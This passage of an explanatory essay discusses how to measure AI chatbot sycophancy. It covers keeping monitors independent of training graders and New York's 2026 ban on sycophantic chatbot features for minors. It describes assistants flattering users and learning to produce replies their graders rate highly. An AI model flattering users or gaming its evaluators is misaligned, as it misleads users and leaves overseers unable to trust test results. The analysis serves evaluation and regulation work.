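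To keep the monitor out of training, a developer can train on one set of prompts with one grader, then monitor with different prompts and a labeller from another company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully did this in their examples. OpenAI used thumbs-up data both in training and in its A/B tests. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade training responses and Claude models again as automated graders in the study, so some of the measured improvement could come from learning to produce responses that Claude models rate highly. Even a separate monitor becomes less independent if developers keep adjusting the training until the assistant passes its tests.

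### New York's law

A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, restricts sycophancy toward minors by AI chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including design features that generate "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". An operator may offer these features only to users it has verified, by an approved method, are not minors. The law covers general chatbots as well as products sold as companions, but exempts systems restricted to purposes such as customer service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, damages and court orders, including orders to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

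New York's chatbot law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, and that the final text dropped that condition. The attorney general can issue regulations, which might settle whether "That's a smart question" counts as flattery.

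An excess-agreement test can't prove that a particular reply broke this law. The ban applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in an interaction, so one clear example can break it even if the overall rate is low. A high rate doesn't show which replies were sycophantic. If an assistant agrees in 8,200 of 10,000 exchanges and an honest one would agree in 7,200, about 1,000 agreements are unexplained, but nobody can tell which ones.

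The test could still support a case in other ways. Because the law prohibits design features, a lawyer might have to show that a flattering reply was more than an accident. A reversal test that finds the same excess across hundreds of prompts would be good evidence of that. The attorney general can also act against an operator that is "about to" break the law, so test results from before a launch could be relevant. Connecticut's law uses a different standard, forbidding companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Under a standard like that, a company whose own tests had revealed a problem would find it hard to call the problem unforeseeable.

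Auditors may become another source of such evidence. California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

A test for minors would need its own baseline. If errors are independent, the honest assistant in the running example agrees with adults 66% of the time, but it would agree with children only 54% of the time if they are right 55% of the time. Using the adult baseline would hide 12 points of excess agreement. Operators may also have trouble separating children's conversations for analysis, because the New York law requires them to delete the information they collect for age checks and forbids using it for anything else. Investigators could avoid this by running reversal tests from accounts set up to look like minors' accounts,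 which would also keep real children's conversations out of the evidence.
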